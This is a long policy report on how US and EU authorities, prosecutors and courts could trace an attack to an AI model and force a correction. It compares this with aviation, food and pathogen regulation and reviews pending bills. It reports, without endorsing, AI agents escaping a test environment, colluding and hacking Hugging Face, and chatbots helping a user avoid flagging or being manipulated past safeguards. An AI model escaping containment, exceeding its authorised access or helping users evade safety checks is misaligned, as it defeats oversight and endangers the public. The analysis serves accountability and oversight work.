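OpenAI led the investigation when its own models broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs an online library of AI models, between 11 and 13 July 2026. The models were acting as agents, which carry out tasks on computers by themselves, in a test of their hacking skills. According to Hiscott and colleagues, the agents got out of an internal environment that was supposed to be secure, and they had been communicating and collaborating before the attack.

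OpenAI also brought in outside groups, including METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research. All three published reports on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack. In the meantime, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. Members of Congress demanded urgent action, according to Hiscott and colleagues, but the detailed technical findings came from OpenAI and the outside groups it had brought in.

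This was a fairly good investigation by the standards of the third job. Outsiders took part, and both they and OpenAI published reports. But it depended on OpenAI's consent, because METR could not have obtained a warrant. A developer could choose a friendlier investigator, withhold some records or refuse to publish.

A biological attack would make such an arrangement harder. The Hugging Face records came from OpenAI's own test, so OpenAI could share them freely. An attacker's chats belong to a customer, and if the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, it restricts disclosing the contents of those chats to private groups as well as to the government. The FBI might also want the chats kept secret until trial. Few outside groups would have both the biological expertise and the security clearance to examine them. The developer's lawyers would also know that a candid report could become evidence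 against the company.

In the hypothetical two-city attack, the FBI reaches the chatbot's provider on day 45. A responsible provider would save the old version of the model, find the fault and perhaps ask CAISI for help. The FBI might not object, but it would have no duty to make sure any of this happened.

### What the European Commission can do

The European Commission has the power that American agencies lack. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. If the tests raise a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk in Europe, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce that risk. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer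 that refuses risks the same maximum fine as one that fails to report an incident.

The Act says that the Commission "may" evaluate a model and "may" request these measures, so it has the authority to act after an attack but could decide not to. It also has to show a risk in Europe, which should not be difficult if Europeans can use the same chatbot with the same weakness, even if everyone who died was American.

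A European order would apply only to the European market. The developer might fix the model everywhere, because keeping a less safe version for Americans would be embarrassing and possibly expensive. It could also withdraw the model from Europe and keep offering it in the United States. The Act's wording covers recalling a model, but the Commission has no better way than anyone else to retrieve copies that people have already downloaded.

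## Can the developer be prosecuted or sued?

A prosecutor would probably not win a conviction unless someone at the developer knew what the user was planning while the model was still helping him. Victims' families could sue without proving that anyone knew. Relatives of people killed in two mass shootings are already suing OpenAI, and one judge has ordered the release of records that the company wanted to keep secret. As of early December 2026, no court had ruled in either set of cases on whether OpenAI is liable.

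### What a prosecutor would have to prove

Federal law offers several ways to charge somebody who helped with a biological or chemical attack:

| Provision of Title 18 | Help it covers | What the helper must know or intend |
|---|---|---|
| Section 175 (biological weapons) | Assisting a foreign state or an organization | That the help is for a biological weapon |
| Section 229 (chemical weapons) | Assisting any person in any way | That the help is for a chemical weapon |
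| Section 842(p) | Teaching someone to make or use a weapon of mass destruction, or distributing information about it | Either an intent that the information be used for a federal crime of violence, or knowledge that the recipient intends to use it for one |
| Section 2339A (material support) | Services, training and expert advice, among other things | That the support will be used for a listed crime, such as a biological or chemical attack |
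| Section 2 (aiding and abetting) | Helping anyone commit any federal crime | An intent to help the crime succeed |

Prosecutors could often easily prove the help itself. A developer whose chatbot explains how to make a weapon has arguably distributed information about it, and section 2339A defines expert advice to include anything drawn from scientific or technical knowledge. But section 175 covers assistance only to a foreign state or an organization, so a prosecutor would have to use one of the other provisions against a company that helped a lone attacker with a biological weapon.

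State of mind is much harder to prove. The law generally treats a company as knowing what its employees know, and a chatbot is not an employee. If an attacker types his plan into a chatbot, nobody at the company may read it. Some federal courts let prosecutors combine what several employees knew, but this doesn't help if none of them knew anything about the user.

It would not be enough for executives to know that some users were dangerous. The Supreme Court treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge only when someone believes a fact is highly probable and takes deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. In 2023 the Court rejected a lawsuit that accused Twitter of aiding an Islamic State attack in Istanbul because the company, though it knew the group used its service, had not consciously taken part in the attack. A chatbot's developer might be somewhat more exposed if the chatbot had answered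 questions about how to kill people, which Twitter had not done. But the Twitter case was civil, and a prosecutor would have to meet the higher criminal standard of proof.

It also matters when the company learns of a user's plan. Suppose an employee reads on Monday that a user wants to poison his parents. If she leaves his account open and the chatbot gives him more instructions on Tuesday, a prosecutor has a plausible case under section 842(p). If she closes the account on Monday, all the help will have come before anyone at the company knew of his plan. These laws give a company a reason to ban a dangerous user but no reason to tell the police about him. OpenAI banned the people who asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons in 2025.

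The developer of an open-weight model is even safer from prosecution, because it publishes the model to everyone and doesn't know who the attacker is. A prosecutor would have to show that the developer released the model intending someone to use it for violence.

A strong criminal case could lead the developer to correct the problem. Federal prosecutors often postpone or drop charges against a company that agrees to reforms, sometimes under an outside monitor. A monitor with access to the model could do much of the work that no agency is required to do, but a company has little reason to accept one unless it fears a conviction.

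### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

Florida has been investigating since April 2026 whether OpenAI committed a crime in connection with the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. James Uthmeier, the state's attorney general, says the accused gunman asked ChatGPT what gun and ammunition to use, Bond reports. OpenAI denies responsibility.

Under Florida law, anyone who "aids, abets, counsels, hires, or otherwise procures" a crime is as guilty as the person who commits it. The word "counsels" seems broad enough to cover a chatbot's advice, but the state's standard jury instructions require that the defendant consciously intended the crime to be committed. Florida has released no evidence that anyone at OpenAI wanted a shooting or knew that one was coming.

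By early December 2026, Florida had announced no charges against the company. In September Uthmeier said he would push for new criminal penalties for companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes, according to WFSU's *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026). He may doubt that existing law is enough, although a prosecutor who thought he could win under it might still want a clearer law.

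Florida has gone further in civil court. In June it became the first state to sue OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*. Kveglis (2026) reports in *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* that on 28 September the state asked the judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models until the company adds safety measures.

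This is the closest thing so far to an attempt to correct a model through the courts. Blaze Media's *OpenAI called its chatbot an 'existential risk.'* (2026), a sympathetic account from a conservative outlet, lists the terms. OpenAI would have to get a third party's approval of its safeguards before developing new models, ban children from ChatGPT, and stop advertising the product as safe. Existing models could stay in use even if OpenAI refused. A similar order after a biological attack would restrict the developer's next model but leave the weakness in the current one.

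### Did the company owe the victims anything?

The families' lawsuits fall into two groups. One is in federal court in Florida and concerns the Florida State shooting. In August, a survivor of that shooting sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). The other group consists of 41 suits in California over the Tumbler Ridge attack. OpenAI had banned the attacker without telling the police. The plaintiffs include the province of British Columbia and the local school district.

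To win a negligence claim, the families must show that OpenAI owed the victims a duty of care, breached it and so caused their injuries. American law generally imposes no duty to protect strangers from other people's crimes. In 1976, California made an exception for psychotherapists whose patients threaten an identifiable person. One Tumbler Ridge plaintiff, a victim's husband, relied on that exception. OpenAI answered in November that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). The company added that none of the attacker's more than 10,000 messages had mentioned the school.

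Even if a court extended the psychotherapist's duty to chatbots, the duty would probably not cover the hypothetical two-city attack, because someone who plans to infect strangers does not threaten an identifiable person. The victims' families would do better to argue that the company's own product created the danger. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret* cites a Mother Jones report that ChatGPT had told the shooter how to avoid being flagged again. If that is true, the plaintiffs in that case can complain about what ChatGPT did as well as what OpenAI's managers failed to do.

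Under product liability law, the families might not have to prove that the company was careless, since a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service and so cannot be a defective product. A 1991 case gives this argument some support. Two people had eaten poisonous mushrooms after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, and a federal appeals court held that the information in a book is not a product.

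Engineers design a chatbot's filters, account controls and other features. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother proceed with product liability claims against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over the design of the app her son had used before he killed himself. After a biological attack, families could argue that a chatbot's filter was badly designed if it had missed months of questions about a pathogen.

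A claim for failure to warn seems weaker. A label saying that the advice is dangerous would not stop a user who is looking for dangerous advice. A warning to the police might help, but the families would again have to argue that the company had a duty to give one.

### Did the model cause the deaths?

In a civil case, the families need to show that the attack would probably have failed without the model, so the model's uplift matters legally. Suppose the model raises a person's chance of success from p₀ to p₁ and never causes anyone to fail. Of the attackers who succeed with the model, the share who would otherwise have failed is (p₁ − p₀)/p₁. This share exceeds one half only if the model more than doubles the chance of success. In the 2025 laboratory trial with beginners, chatbots raised success on a typical task by an estimated factor of about 1.4, with wide uncertainty, which would give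 a share of only 29%. The families could not win with statistics like these, so they would need evidence about the particular attacker, such as his chat logs.

The company could also argue that the killer's free choice broke the chain of causation. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, victims sued companies that made the type of fertiliser used in the bomb, and a federal appeals court threw out the case because the bombers' crime was the legal cause of the deaths. OpenAI makes a similar argument about the Florida State shooting. It says that it could not have known what the gunman planned (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*) and that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

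Courts can still hold a company liable for harm caused by someone else's crime if the risk of that very crime is what made the company's conduct careless. This would help victims' families after a biological attack. The large developers test whether their models can help with biological weapons and publish the results, so it would be hard for them to call such an attack unforeseeable. A drawback of the rule is that a developer that never ran the tests would leave less evidence against itself.

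The widow of Robert Stevens, a Florida photo editor and the first person killed by the anthrax letters, sued the federal government over security at its laboratory. In 2008 Florida's Supreme Court held that a laboratory handling such material must take reasonable care to keep it from people who might spread it. The government settled in 2011 for $2.5 million without admitting fault. A court might hesitate to treat advice like a physical pathogen, but the case shows that an organization whose carelessness made a biological attack possible is not automatically excused because someone else carried it out deliberately.

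### Section 230 and the First Amendment

Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, an online service is not treated as the publisher or speaker of information someone else provided. Since 1996, it has protected websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. A chatbot's answer is different because the company's own model writes it.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* (2026) argues that an AI company is responsible for creating the text its AI generates and gets no Section 230 protection. A federal court reasoned similarly in March 2026 about fraudulent advertisements that Meta's AI tools had helped to write. Scammers supplied the idea, but the judge called the resulting language "still the creation of Meta", according to Goldman's *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026).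 The plaintiffs later lost on other grounds. A developer would have a better argument if its chatbot had only repeated a web page or a file that the attacker uploaded, because someone else provided that text.

Section 230 may also have become less useful for ending a case early. *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (Masnick, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the federal appeals court that covers California ruled that the section is a defence against liability, not immunity from being sued. Masnick strongly criticises the ruling because he sees the early dismissal of baseless cases as the section's main benefit.

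The First Amendment is the more serious obstacle. OpenAI argues that conversations with chatbots are protected speech. A widow suing over the Florida State shooting replied in October that free speech protections do not cover the company's conduct (Capriel 2026, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

In 1997 a federal appeals court let the families of three murder victims sue the publisher of *Hit Man*, a contract-killing manual that the murderer had used. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the argument, that it intended to help murderers, and no AI developer would concede that. Early in the Character.AI case, the judge was not yet prepared to accept that a chatbot's output is speech. If higher courts agree with her, developers would largely lose their free-speech defence.

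Plaintiffs try to avoid both defences by suing over a product's design instead of its content. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* reports that in June 2026 a California judge upheld a verdict against Meta and YouTube because there was substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed the plaintiff regardless of the content she saw. This approach fits a weapons case less well, because the complaint there is entirely about content. A chatbot with the same design would have done no harm if it had given the attacker useless advice.

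### Could lawsuits take the place of an agency?

Supporters of liability can argue that lawsuits would hold a developer accountable better than an agency would. Families and their lawyers have a stronger reason than the FBI to find out why the safeguards failed. They can sue without a new law from Congress, and a company that expects to pay for its mistakes has a reason to prevent them. OpenAI is already under considerable legal pressure. Eight more state attorneys general each sued it on 14 October 2026 over the risks to children and other vulnerable users, according to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026).

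Lawsuits would also help with tracing. A company that can reasonably expect a lawsuit must preserve relevant evidence, which would probably include the version of the model that the attacker used. Plaintiffs can demand internal emails and question employees under oath. Federal courts do not let plaintiffs use a later repair as proof that the original product was defective, so fear of looking guilty need not stop a company from fixing a fault.

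In the Tumbler Ridge cases, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the parties on 3 December to file largely unredacted versions of the lawsuits by 8 December, which will make public much of what the attacker and ChatGPT wrote to each other. OpenAI had objected that this might harm the Canadian police investigation, but no Canadian authority had formally asked for secrecy, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). Corley also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT. This is an early sign of how courts may read the Act, though another judge could disagree.

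The public would learn less after a biological attack. The judge let the parties black out instructions for making weapons, and in a biological case those passages would be the most important part of the record. The FBI would probably ask for secrecy until the criminal trial ended. Each side's experts could still examine the material in private, but their findings might not reach other developers with the same weakness.

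Delay is a bigger problem, because a dangerous weakness in a chatbot needs attention within days. More than a year and a half after the Florida State shooting, OpenAI was still asking the court to dismiss the families' amended claims (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). The judge in the Tumbler Ridge cases was due to consider on 17 December whether they belong in British Columbia instead. The Stevens case took about eight years.

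The case may also settle before a court decides it. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle the mother's lawsuit and several others, and did not disclose the terms. A settlement may get a family money sooner and spare them a painful trial, but the public may never learn what was wrong with the product. Damages also don't require a company to change anything. A judge can order changes, as Florida has asked, but would need expert help to decide which changes would work and whether the company had made them.

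Deterrence works best on a company that has a lot to lose and expects the courts to make it pay. If a jury awarded $10 million for each of the 90 deaths in the hypothetical attack, the total would be $900 million. A leading developer could probably pay that, but a small one would go bankrupt long before paying that much, so the prospect of a larger award would not make it more careful. Legislatures can also weaken deterrence. Marcus writes in *Maybe Section 230 doesn't shield AI companies from liability, after all* that OpenAI supported an Illinois bill to shield AI companies from liability for harms on the scale of 100 deaths or serious injuries. The 90 deaths plus ten serious illnesses would reach that threshold.

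The families in the hypothetical case would almost certainly sue the provider of the hosted chatbot, which has the money and the logs. The provider would blame the open-weight model on the laptop. That model's developer might be a foreign company with no American assets, and it would have no logs. The developer could also argue, more plausibly than the chatbot's provider, that it had only published a model and that whoever modified it afterwards had removed the safeguards. If the families won anyway, the court could order the developer to pay and to stop distributing the model, but could not recall the copies already downloaded.

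## Is the missing mandate a real gap?

The missing mandate is a real gap if the attacker used a hosted model, because other people can keep using the model and its provider can correct it. The gap is much smaller with an open-weight model, because nobody can correct the copies people already have. Doctors and detectives don't need a different plan in either case because of AI's involvement.

Few people have debated this question directly. Most of the argument in Washington in late 2026 is about AI agents that hacked computer systems. Johnson (2026), in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, reports that in early December House Democrats signalled they wanted new guardrails for AI companies, while Republicans complained that the government was not enforcing existing laws. The Super Intelligence Force also starts from existing law, according to LBC's *Trump launches 'Super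 Intelligence Force' to oversee AI policy* (2026).

On the other side, *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, calls the status quo "insufficient". Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, compares the present with the end of the Cold War and the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the government was still organized for an earlier world. Both are about AI risks in general. Nobody seems to have written out the case for leaving the plans for biological and chemical attacks unchanged, so that case is largely a reconstruction from how the plans work.

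### The case for leaving the plans alone

Plans for the medical response to an attack work best if they don't depend on the attacker's tools. Doctors facing an unexplained outbreak may not know for days whether anyone caused it, let alone whether the attacker used a chatbot, so a plan that began with that question wouldn't help them during those days. Planners would also have to rewrite it whenever the technology changed. In the hypothetical two-city attack, hospitals would do the same things on the first day whichever model the attacker had used. But that isn't a reason for officials to leave the model in service. Police who find a store of a biological agent secure it so that nobody else can use it, while a hosted chatbot with a dangerous weakness stays open to everyone until its provider acts.

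Responders also need to know what the agent is more than who explained it. A chat log might name the agent, but the FBI can already get the log and pass it on. Filippa Lentzos, a security researcher at King's College London, expects AI to amplify the expertise of organisations that already have specialists and laboratories, according to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*. If she is right, investigators should concentrate on people, laboratories and materials.

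Digi24 also describes an alleged 2025 plot in India in which a doctor and others reportedly asked chatbots and AI search tools about the toxin ricin. It is not clear whether the answers helped them. Police can pursue suspects without knowing this, but a company would need to know it to determine whether its safeguards had failed.

A defender of the present arrangement could also argue that nobody traces an attack to a textbook or a search engine. The comparison works well if the chatbot only repeated facts from a library, but it is weaker if the chatbot spent months answering the attacker's follow-up questions and correcting his mistakes, which no textbook can do. A provider can also change a hosted chatbot for every user at once, whereas a publisher can only stop selling a book. The publisher of *Hit Man*, a contract-killing manual, stopped selling it in 1999, when it settled with the victims'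 families, but the text kept circulating online.

Developers have their own reasons to fix a failure. Hersman and Nelson think AI companies made their safety commitments because of both genuine concern and the risk of liability. Such motives can be strong, as an older case shows. In 1982, somebody poisoned Tylenol capsules in the Chicago area and killed seven people. Johnson & Johnson, whose subsidiary made the drug, recalled about 31 million bottles without waiting for an order. But the company acted only on its own product, and it took a regulator to extend protection to other companies' medicines. Within about six weeks, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required tamper-resistant packaging for most non-prescription medicines.

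Some people doubt that AI companies have enough incentive to manage these risks. CNAS argues that private companies lack the national-security expertise and commercial incentives to do so, and Hersman and Nelson say that major developers have backtracked on safety commitments. Senator Josh Hawley evidently also thinks the incentives are too weak, since he has proposed making developers liable for hacking by their AI agents, which he says would give them "every incentive to keep their products safe", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*.

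In the two-city case, bad publicity would probably lead the provider to make some correction, but it might prefer a cheap one if a thorough one would drive away biologists who pay for its service.

The last argument on this side is that a new body would add confusion in an emergency. The FBI, HHS, Homeland Security and the health departments of two cities would already be trying to share evidence. Another investigator might question the same witnesses or reveal something the FBI wanted to keep secret. This is a good reason not to create a new responder, but it counts only weakly against giving the duty to an existing agency. The FBI would reach the chatbot's provider on day 45, so work on the model would begin weeks after the hospitals had organised their response. CNAS itself warns against burdensome regulation and mainly wants better links between responding agencies, along with a way to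 review incidents afterwards.

Funding to trace AI models would achieve little unless investigators also got better at identifying attackers, because they will seldom have a chat log to examine if they cannot find the attacker. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense thinks the country is "still not fully ready to determine responsibility for the next biological attack", according to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire.

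### What a hosted chatbot changes

Arresting an attacker removes only one of a hosted model's users, and there is evidence that others try similar things. According to Digi24, Anthropic reported in September 2026 five cases of worrying biological research involving Claude, and some of those users got around its restrictions after it blocked their first requests. Hundreds of people asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons in the summer of 2025. Most may have been curious, but news of a successful attack could attract imitators to the chatbot the attacker used.

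How much this matters depends on uplift. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten users of a chatbot are each planning an attack. One succeeds and the police arrest him. If each of the other nine has a 2% chance of success with the chatbot's help, and they act independently, the chance of at least one more attack is about 17% (1 − 0.98⁹). If a correction removed all the uplift, leaving each with a 1% chance, the figure would fall to about 9%. If the chatbot gave no uplift, correcting it would not change these odds.

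Officials would not know which of these possibilities was closer to the truth until someone examined what the chatbot had told the attacker. So even people who doubt that AI helps attackers much have a reason to want the attack traced to the model.

A provider may be able to fix a faulty filter within days, but only after it learns what went wrong, which in the two-city case would be day 45 at the earliest. The warrant would go to the provider's lawyers, who might not tell its engineers, particularly if a court had ordered secrecy. Even if the engineers heard at once and fixed the filter in four days, other users would have had access to the weakness for seven weeks after the release. The argument from speed is sound, but a mandate would save only the time lost after day 45, unless it also helped investigators find the chatbot sooner.

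Other companies' models may have the same weakness. Meyer (2026) reports in *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* that all four chatbots GAO tested helped with attack plans, though this does not show that they share one fault. The provider in the two-city case would have little reason to warn its competitors, so a mandate could lead to a warning that the provider probably would not give voluntarily.

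A developer that investigates itself also has a conflict of interest. SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks* reports that critics make this complaint about AI-driven hacks, which the companies largely investigate and report themselves. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues that even the state transparency laws leave developers "grading their own homework". In the two-city case, the provider would look better if the attacker had used an ingenious workaround than if an employee had ignored a warning. This conflict is a reason to have someone else check the provider's account, but an outside investigator would still need the provider's help because it would know its own systems best.

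Lessons can also be lost if the inquiry ends once the culprit is identified. A criminal trial decides whether the defendant is guilty, and there may be no trial if the attacker pleads guilty or, like Bruce Ivins and the Las Vegas bomber, dies. Families can still sue, but they may wait years for the records. Some members of Congress want developers to preserve forensic records after AI incidents so that investigators can learn from them, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026).

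Even officials who prefer to work with existing law accept part of this case. Jay Clayton, who heads the Super Intelligence Force, said in October that Americans want to know that "the government is the cop on the beat". MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) reports that after the incident with the visa applications, the government had told Anthropic to help those affected patch their systems and to prevent a repeat. According to Stan, the force's leaders also warned companies that they would not tolerate "inadequate corrective action". Somebody in government would have to examine a correction to know whether it was adequate, and the remaining disagreement is over whether the law should assign that duty.

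### If the attacker used an open-weight model

The argument from quick correction fails when the model is on the attacker's laptop. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) imagined a similar case, in which a developer publishes a powerful model and people find a cheap way around its safeguards within months. They concluded that nobody can "unrelease" such a model and that the government should concentrate on prevention.

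With a downloaded model, the risk of repeat use remains and may be greater, because no provider can see who is asking or close an account. But it would be misleading to call this a gap in the mandate, because an agency with a duty to stop the other users would have no way to do it. The comparison with a textbook is also stronger, because the developer has no more control over existing copies than a publisher has over books already sold, although the model can still answer questions that a book can't.

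The conflict of interest is less serious for open-weight models, because anyone with the files can test them and the developer isn't the only source of evidence about how they behave. Outsiders can find faults in hosted models too, but the developer can stop them by closing their accounts. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models, opened an internal investigation after Peter Garrigan, an outside researcher, found that users could manipulate its Kimi model into giving instructions for biological weapons, according to Fox News' *Moonshot AI probes Kimi model after bioweapon instruction findings* (2026). The company had enough incentive to investigate even though it is outside the United States, but that doesn't show that it would share its results with the FBI or change its next model.

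The argument about lost lessons is the strongest. An official who knew what advice the model gave could warn laboratories and suppliers, and the developers of other models could test for the same weakness. The government may not learn these things in advance. PYMNTS's *White House Tests AI Hackers, Skips Open Models* reports that, according to two people who spoke to Reuters, the government's voluntary programme for testing advanced models before release will not cover open-weight ones. For the open-weight model, the missing duty is therefore mostly to find out what advice it gave and tell others.

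Assigning that duty in advance would also save time. Wasil and colleagues note that the government might have only days or weeks to respond to an AI emergency, and they recommend deciding beforehand which agency does what. In the two-city case, an agency with a duty to trace the models would have a reason to request work on the damaged laptop that the FBI might otherwise skip.

### How other fields trace harm to a product

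American authorities already look beyond the culprit in several fields. The powers they have for doing so differ a good deal.

| Field | What triggers action | Who must cooperate | Power to order a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreaks of food poisoning | Usually a group of matching infections | Most food companies, which must keep records of suppliers and business customers | The FDA can order recalls of most foods, but the Agriculture Department cannot order one for meat |
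| Aviation accidents | A civil aircraft accident | Airlines, manufacturers and witnesses, under subpoena if necessary | The investigators have none, but the aviation regulator does |
| Firearm tracing | A request from police who have recovered a gun | Licensed makers, importers and dealers, within 24 hours | None over a gun's design, though a dealer can lose its licence |
| Dangerous pathogens | Possession or transfer, before any harm | Every laboratory that holds a listed agent, with limited exemptions | Regulators can suspend or revoke a laboratory's registration |

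Food investigators have the clearest route from patients to a product. Since 1996 the CDC has run PulseNet, a network of laboratories that compare the genetic fingerprints of bacteria from patients in different states. Matching fingerprints suggest a common source, so officials ask the patients what they ate, then follow company records back to a farm or factory. A 2002 bioterrorism law, passed after the anthrax letters, gave the FDA the power to require many of these records. The FDA must usually give a company the chance to recall a food voluntarily before ordering a recall.

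Investigators can trace an illness to contaminated food by finding the same bacteria in the patient and the food. A chatbot's advice leaves no such evidence in the victims, so investigators have to find the attacker before they can find the chatbot. A food recall is also easier to justify than shutting down a chatbot, because contaminated food may hurt anyone who eats it, while nearly all of a chatbot's users are harmless.

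People who want independent inquiries into AI usually use aviation as their model. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) must investigate civil aircraft accidents whether or not anyone broke the law. It lets the airline and the manufacturer contribute technical experts but keeps their lawyers out. Plaintiffs cannot use its conclusions as evidence in a suit for damages, which makes it easier for companies to be frank.

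The NTSB can only recommend changes. *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, was urging Congress to end a months-long standoff over aviation safety measures. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground an aircraft at once, but it must first decide to. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, and another crashed in Ethiopia less than five months later. The same flight-control software had activated before both crashes. The FAA grounded the type three days after the second crash. A mandate to investigate therefore does not guarantee a quick correction, even in a field with a strong regulator.

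Unlike a crash, which is obvious, a chatbot's part in an attack may stay hidden for weeks. The NTSB also hands the lead to the FBI if the attorney general, after consulting the NTSB's chair, decides that a deliberate crime may have caused the crash. Under the same rule, an agency that investigates AI incidents would be secondary to the FBI throughout the two-city case. It could still examine the chatbot, but the FBI would control the evidence.

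The government has tried to copy the NTSB for computer security. President Biden set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021, and a Senate hearing record compares its job to the NTSB's. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members in January 2025. Because Biden had created the board without a statute, the next administration could end its work without asking Congress.

Firearm tracing is closer to identifying a perpetrator than to correcting a product. Police send the serial number of a recovered gun to the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which follows the records from the manufacturer to the first retail buyer. The trail may end there if the buyer resold the gun privately. A successful trace identifies the buyer but doesn't show whether the gun's design should change, and ATF has no power to change it.

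A hosted chatbot's account records can help investigators trace a user, much as a gun dealer's records help them trace a buyer, and may reveal far more about what the user intended. An open-weight model is harder to trace to a user. Investigators who recover the attacker's copy may be able to identify the model, but every copy is identical and there may be no record of who downloaded it.

Controls on dangerous pathogens show how a response can go beyond punishing the offender. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with white-supremacist ties, obtained plague bacteria from a commercial supplier under false pretences. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud. Congress responded in 1996 by ordering HHS to regulate transfers of such agents, and in 2002 it extended the controls to laboratories that only possess the agents. The CDC enforced these rules in 2019 when it halted work on listed agents at the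 Army laboratory where Ivins had worked, because of safety failures that included problems with wastewater. The government has also imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to a Science report listed by Homeland Security News Wire.

It would be hard to apply the same system to a general chatbot. Regulators can inspect a few hundred laboratories, and the FBI can check the people who handle the agents, but a popular chatbot has many millions of users. The pathogen rules also control physical material and leave most published knowledge about it unrestricted. A hosted chatbot supplies knowledge, but its provider can restrict the service, so controls on suppliers are at least a partial guide to regulating it. Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, they can run it on a laptop with no supplier for regulators to inspect.

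## What has been proposed, and would it work?

Each of the main proposals would add one missing piece, such as a plan, a duty to report, a team of experts, an agency in charge or a power to order changes. Only some of them are aimed mainly at a biological attack. The bill that would give the government the strongest powers appeared in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems.

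### Plans and exercises

The simplest proposal is to add AI to agencies' existing emergency plans. Wasil and colleagues argued for this in 2024, noting that the federal government's National Preparedness Report left AI out. They wanted written plans for particular AI emergencies, with triggers for activating each one, flowcharts of who does what, and contact details for officials at AI companies. Regular drills would test the plans. A new office, modelled on the White House's pandemic-preparedness office, would write the plans and alert the president's advisers in an emergency.

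They also proposed a hotline whose staff could recognise an AI emergency, and government auditors based inside the leading AI companies, like the resident inspectors nuclear regulators keep at power plants. An auditor who attended safety meetings might hear about a dangerous user or a weak filter months before an attack.

Two bipartisan bills in Congress have proposed something close to this for public health. In the 2023–24 Congress, H.R. 4704, from Anna Eshoo and Dan Crenshaw, would have required the preparedness office at HHS to assess whether existing biodefence and public-health systems were ready for the risks from AI. In the present Congress, S. 501, from Ted Budd and Ed Markey, would require HHS to write a national strategy for AI-related threats to public health. Neither bill had reached a committee vote, according to a list that Sherwood-Randall and colleagues compiled in the summer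 of 2026.

Plans and drills take mostly staff time, and the president could order them immediately. But a plan that lists whom an FBI agent should call at an AI developer does not require the developer to act on the call.

### Warnings about models and reports about users

The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* proposes a clearinghouse to find dangers before anyone exploits them. Congress would pay the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, to run it. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to send the office the results of their tests for dangerous capabilities. The office would sort the reports and pass each one to a working group of agencies, companies and outside experts. Separate groups, each under a lead agency, would deal with biological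 and chemical weapons. The design borrows from computer security, where people who find a flaw usually tell those who can fix it before they publish.

The clearinghouse would need about $8 million a year at first to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports, a small sum for a federal programme. Getting the reports would be harder. The proposal relied partly on President Biden's order on reporting safety tests, and warned that the next administration might overturn it. President Trump did, so Congress would have to create a new duty to report.

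The proposal also deliberately leaves out incidents. The Federation calls incident reporting valuable but separate, because its own system is meant to act before an incident happens. The working group on biological weapons could still help after an attack, because its members would already know the right people at each company and could warn them about a shared weakness.

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act in the House on 25 June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026). The bill would give developers seven days after discovering a dangerous incident to tell the Commerce Department, which would have to inform Congress within 48 hours in the most serious cases. Among other things, it covers models that try to evade human control, unauthorised access to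 a model's parameters, and incidents involving potential chemical, biological or nuclear threats.

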